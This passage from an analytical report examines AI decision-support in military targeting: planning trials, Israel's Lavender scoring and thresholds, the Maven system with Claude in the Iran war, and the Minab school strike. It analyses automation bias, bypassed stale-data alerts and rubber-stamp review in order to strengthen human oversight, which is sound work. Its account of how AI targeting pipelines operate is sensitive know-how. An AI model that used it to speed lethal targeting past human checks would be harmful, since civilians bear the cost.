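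Applied to weapon matching, NATO's approach would start during design, when programmers decide whether the tool rechecks an edited plan. During testing, the Air Force would measure how many flawed plans crews catch. Once the tool was in use, units would record which plans staff rejected and why. A sudden drop in rejections would prompt a review, because it might mean either that the software had improved or that people had stopped checking. Developers and testers would therefore start work before a commander sees the tool, whereas CSET's questions help the commander decide whether to use it for a given job.

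### Faster plans and slower checks

Faster planning can leave a commander with alternatives if the situation changes. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could take several routes to its target, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, intelligence and protection. Software can work out many of these combinations, and it retains the background documents. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems (2025)* notes that greater speed and scale could bring humanitarian as well as strategic advantages, but warns of risks in how people interact with the software.

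Checking plans has not sped up as much as writing them. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check a plan. The ten plans that the software generated in eight seconds would take 20 minutes to check, longer than the 16 minutes people took to write three of their own. Checking only the top three would take six minutes, ten fewer than people took. But the same software ranks the plans. If it does not account for cloud, all three may depend on infrared weapons, and if all ten share that flaw, they give a commander less choice than three plans that differ.

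Two of the tools in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to look through those for one problem. People therefore judge only the few options the software shows them.

How good the software must be depends on how the force uses the time it saves. Combining the pace in MASH with the viability scores from DASH gives a rough illustration. In ten hours, a team working alone at one plan an hour would produce ten plans, about five of them flawed if 48% were viable. A team using software at six plans an hour would produce 60. About two of those would be flawed if 97% were viable, and 18 if 70% were. About 91% would have to be viable for the team using software to produce no more flawed plans than the unaided team.

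A supporter of the software could reply that even at 70% the team would have 42 sound plans instead of five. That argument is strong if a flawed plan only wastes fuel, but weak if it loses an aircraft or kills civilians. It also ignores the time needed to check plans. At six plans an hour, the team has ten minutes for each and may miss flaws it would have caught at a slower pace. If commanders kept the pace at two plans an hour, the team would have 30 minutes for each and could use the software's speed to check more thoroughly. The shortage of checking time is therefore partly the commanders' choice, an example of what Amoroso and colleagues call induced scarcity.

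The trials could settle more of this dispute than they have so far. The Air Force says its researchers collected data on workload and teamwork in DASH 2, but it has reported only the general finding that AI speeds up decisions while people stay central. In MASH, battle managers had the job of finding faults in the software's logic. A crew running an attack would have much less attention for that. The organisers could plant known flaws in some plans, run the scenario at full pace, and count how many flaws crews catch and how many sound plans they reject. They could then repeat the test with more plans per hour to find the rate at which crews can no longer check them reliably.

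No simulation can establish whether a plan would defeat a real enemy, because judges can score the plan only against the scenario's assumptions. The 2025 scores are also a poor guide to what a mature product could do, because the teams in DASH 2 had only two weeks to write their code. Claude said that a system for real use would take longer to develop and that people would have to check its plans "for the foreseeable future". After DASH 3, Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

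## Target recommendation in war: Lavender in Gaza and Maven in Iran

Israel has used software that recommends targets in Gaza, and the United States has used it in Iran. A wrong entry on a target list can lead to the deaths of a family or a school full of children, whereas a flawed plan in the Las Vegas trials only lowered a team's score. There is also much less evidence from these wars than from the trials, because both armed forces keep the software secret. Most public information comes from anonymous officers, official denials and leaks from an inquiry that the Pentagon has not released.

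### A score for each person

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) use a program called Habsora ("the gospel") to suggest buildings and other objects for analysts to examine. A separate program, Lavender, deals with people. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the magazine +972, gives the fullest account of it, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a machine-learning system that learns the traits of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then searches surveillance data on most of Gaza's population for people who share them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of traits such a system could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often.

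Lavender gives each person a score from 1 to 100, according to Fortune (2024), which recounted officers' claims but could not verify them. The system reportedly listed as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn scores into a list. Abraham's sources said the number of names kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold and how broadly it defined a militant. Under a broad definition, the list began to include police officers and civil-defence workers, whose communications can resemble those of militants. An officer quoted by Ynetnews described constant pressure to provide more targets, and lowering the threshold is the quickest way to provide them.

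### What a lower threshold does

Suppose that software scores 1,030,000 people, of whom 30,000 are militants. All the figures below are invented.

| Threshold | Militants listed | Others listed | Total listed | Share wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 6% |
| 80 | 21,000 | 2,500 | 23,500 | 11% |
| 70 | 25,500 | 10,000 | 35,500 | 28% |
| 60 | 28,500 | 30,000 | 58,500 | 51% |

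Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 12,000 names, of which 7,500 are wrong, even though the list as a whole is still 72% right. Lowering it from 70 to 60 adds 3,000 militants and 20,000 other people. The errors grow this fast because few militants are left to find, while nearly a million other people could still be mistaken for them.

As with the "hostile" labels in the earlier example, overall accuracy hides how many people are wrongly listed. At a threshold of 60, the software still correctly classifies 97% of the people it scores, but more than half of the people on the list should not be there.

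An accuracy figure for a list is also valid only for the threshold at which it was measured. Analysts who sampled the list at a threshold of 80 would find that about 89% of the names were right. If commanders then lowered the threshold to 70 and kept quoting 89%, they would understate the share of errors by more than half.

Ynetnews reports that intelligence staff checked a random sample and concluded that Lavender was 90% accurate, after which the IDF approved its extensive use. Abraham puts the sample at several hundred names. If 10% of the 37,000 names on the list were wrong, it contained 3,700 people who were not militants. The Lieber Institute notes that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

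The sample leaves that number quite uncertain. If analysts checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the true error rate could plausibly lie between 7% and 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people. The rate would also have changed whenever the army moved the threshold or changed its definition of a militant. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds no indication that the IDF had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

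### Twenty seconds for each name

According to the officers, the army let staff adopt the list early in the war without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for a score. Longreads (2024) quotes one who said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". That officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm the person was male.

Checking that a target is male can catch an error only when the person is a woman, for example because a militant has passed his phone to his sister. If a fifth of the 3,700 wrong entries were women, the check would remove 740 names and leave 2,960 errors. The error rate would fall from 10% to about 8%.

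At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working eight-hour days could finish in just over three weeks. That would have been slow for an army at war, but possible. Commanders could have accepted fewer targets or assigned more analysts, so much of the shortage of time resulted from their choices.

Abraham also describes a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted officers when a listed man entered his family's home. If Lavender had listed him by mistake, a strike on the home could also kill his relatives. According to the officers, the man had sometimes left before the bomb fell, and nobody had checked his location again. A careful review of his identity would not have shown that he had left.

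### The Israeli military's account

The IDF (2024) rejects these reports in a statement last updated on 19 October 2026. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about operatives of armed groups, and calls the claim that its tools select targets autonomously "completely false".

| | The officers' account | The IDF's account |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A score for each person and a list of suspected militants | Cross-referenced intelligence, not a list of people eligible to attack |
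| What users see of its uncertainty | No duty to look at the reasons or raw data behind a score | Analysts examine the available intelligence; no mention of scores or error rates |
| Who can reject an entry, and how quickly | An officer, often in about 20 seconds | An analyst, an authorised intelligence officer and a commander; no times given |
| Limits | In the first weeks, up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | An individual assessment of civilian harm for every strike |

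The two accounts are partly compatible, because the IDF mainly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. The IDF could have required an independent examination even if officers spent only 20 seconds on it.

The officers and the IDF disagree about whether Lavender makes predictions. In a reply to the Guardian in April 2024, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. The score the officers describe, from 1 to 100 for likely membership, is such a prediction. The officers are anonymous, and the IDF has an interest in denying their claims. An outsider could settle the matter by inspecting the database, which the IDF has not made public.

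Lavender's defenders also argue that its mistakes face further checks before a strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports the view of two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, that such tools are only "a very preliminary" part of targeting and that more careful work follows. If later reviewers caught nine in ten of the errors, 370 of the 3,700 wrongly flagged people would remain. The argument depends on those reviewers gathering their own evidence rather than each assuming that somebody else has. The reported 20-second checks suggest that some did make that assumption.

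### How Maven grew

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 for the narrower task of finding vehicles and other objects in drone video, because it was collecting far more footage than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one program. The system also classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

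The published accuracy figures for Maven cover only image recognition and are old. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Military Times was still quoting roughly 60% in March 2026. Image recognition has improved much since 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to what Maven can do now. Camouflage is still a problem, though. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged.

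A 2024 CSET study by Emelia Probasco reported that about 20 people using Maven could do the work of a targeting cell of some 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The 18th Airborne Corps set a goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes an interface that lets staff plan strikes in minutes, rather than hours or days, by clicking, dragging and dropping.

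Maven now also includes Anthropic's language model, Claude, even though a dispute led the Pentagon to blacklist the company days after the Iran war began. Reports differ on what Claude does. Military Times reports that it ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the war's first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. This distinction is less important because a ranking can still determine which targets people look at.

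Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 announced Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Like the linked tools in the Las Vegas trials, these agents could make checking harder if people saw only the finished plan. But if the Pentagon assigned one agent to look for reasons to reject a target, checking could become easier.

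| | What reports describe | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Classified objects, ranked targets, suggested weapons and strike packages | Which outputs come from Claude and which from other software |
| What users see of its uncertainty | Alerts about outdated intelligence in the Pentagon's target-development platform | Whether Maven's users see those alerts, or any calibrated confidence figure |
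| Who can reject a target, and how quickly | People have final authority over what to strike and when | How many people review each target, for how long, and how often they reject one |
| Limits | Human approval of strikes | Whether the software blocks protected sites or targets with old data |

### The first day of the Iran war

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI helped staff process vast amounts of information while people made the final decisions.

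People did not have to decide on targets at the pace of the strikes, which at a thousand in a day was one every 86 seconds. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), the senator refers to preselected lists of verified targets. Other senators wrote that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Unlike a Patriot crew, staff could have checked many of these targets before anyone was under fire.

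One of the targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified by name 157 people killed there, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media first gave a higher toll, and a local prosecutor revised it to 156 in April.

A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reported in September that a US Tomahawk cruise missile struck the school. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile. Munitions hit the building twice within a short interval. The second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first.

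Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike on the school was indiscriminate and a war crime. The mission concluded that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had acted recklessly. The US government disputes any intent, and President Trump said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose, but the mission's finding of recklessness does not require intent.

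### How the school stayed on the list

The school had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. A wall separated it from the neighbouring naval base between 2013 and 2016. An analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) showed separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. The school also had its own website.

US records were out of date. A letter from 25 senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) cites press reports that an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the remark in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. Just Security reports that Central Command staff then used the old data to create coordinates for the strike without checking them against current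 images.

*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) reports that senior commanders bypassed alerts in critical databases that the intelligence was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the Pentagon's target-development platform had these alerts built in.

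Such an alert is a simple uncertainty display. It gives no probability, but it warns the user that the label "military facility" may be out of date, as it was in this case. A confidence figure from image recognition would have been less useful, because software could match the building to its record with 99% confidence without detecting that the building's use had changed.

There may have been too many alerts for a commander to treat each as a sign of something unusual, for example if 400 of 1,000 targets had one. But 20 analysts spending an hour on each target could have rechecked all 400 in two and a half working days, and the planning took weeks.

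A stricter design would take a target off the list when its intelligence passed a certain age and restore it only after somebody had reviewed recent images. This would turn the alert into a fail-safe limit. A commander in a hurry might still need to override it, but the software could require a named officer to approve each exception, so that nobody could dismiss hundreds of warnings at once.

### Whether AI played a part

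No public evidence shows that an AI model chose the school. US records had listed the site as military for years, and former military officials who spoke to Semafor blamed people who had supplied Maven with old data. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that Maven recommended the site. Longer accounts of Bloomberg's reporting do not include that claim. One of them, The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, concludes that available reports do not establish that AI independently decided to attack. Maven may still have ranked the school or included it in a strike package, as it did with other targets, but no published finding confirms this.

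There is better evidence that reliance on AI weakened the human checks. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises what officials told Bloomberg about the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. They said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. This too is automation bias, since staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

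This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If alerts about old intelligence existed, staff who expected the software to flag it were partly right. The alerts may have appeared in a database that commanders or their staff consulted but not on the screens of people working in Maven. Or the two sets of sources may be describing different stages of the process.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Even if that is correct, the division of responsibility was dangerous because some users thought the software was checking the age of the data, while Palantir thought that was the users' job. After the strike became public, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed.

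The Pentagon could clear up much of this by releasing its report. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a version in April, and the command has held it since. A US official told CNN that the report was delayed because the failures went back years, involved several layers and needed further examination. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November. As of 22 November the Pentagon had still not given a cause, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which draws on an article in The Atlantic.

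The public therefore still does not know several facts that matter for judging the override: who approved the school as a target, how long that person spent on it, whether the screen showed the age of the data, and how many other targets had the same warning.

### An override in name only?

Critics argue that people who approve targets in large numbers and under time pressure have an override in name only. The reports on Lavender support this view. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male can reject the recommendation but has no information that would give them a reason to. In the laboratory experiments, many people gave up correct answers because of a machine's random advice, which suggests that more time alone would not be enough.

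The Minab case supports the criticism less directly. The planners had weeks, and someone had warned them, so they had a real chance to override the target list and remove the school, but the commanders preferred speed. Slower software might not have changed that preference, but fast software may have encouraged it by making 1,000 strikes possible on the first day.

The main reply is that people also choose wrong targets without such tools. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. CIA staff had picked the wrong building while trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch the mistake still had the embassy's old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. The case closely resembles Minab, but it involved no machine-learning system. Software might have prevented both errors,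 because comparing old and new satellite images of a thousand sites is tedious for people and well suited to a machine. RUSI accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts make much more accurate decisions.

This reply is a convincing defence of using software to check targets, but a weaker defence of using it to produce more of them. If planners get 2% of targets wrong, striking 50 targets a day leads to one wrong strike, and striking 1,000 leads to 20. To keep wrong strikes to one a day at 1,000 targets, the error rate would have to fall to 0.1%. Nobody has published evidence that Maven or Lavender lowered error rates by close to a factor of 20.

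Supporters also argue that mistakes are easier to trace in software, which leaves records, than in a conversation between officers. The Minab case partly supports this, because the analyst's 2019 note survived and people could later establish that the system had issued alerts. But records help only if someone independent can read them. CNN's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, even though it could have helped commanders still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes.

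Without identifying any targets, both armed forces could publish figures such as the typical time people spend on an approval and the share of recommendations they reject. The rejection rate would be especially useful where the error rate is known. If 10% of the names on a list are wrong and reviewers reject only 1% of all the names, they have caught at most a tenth of the errors.
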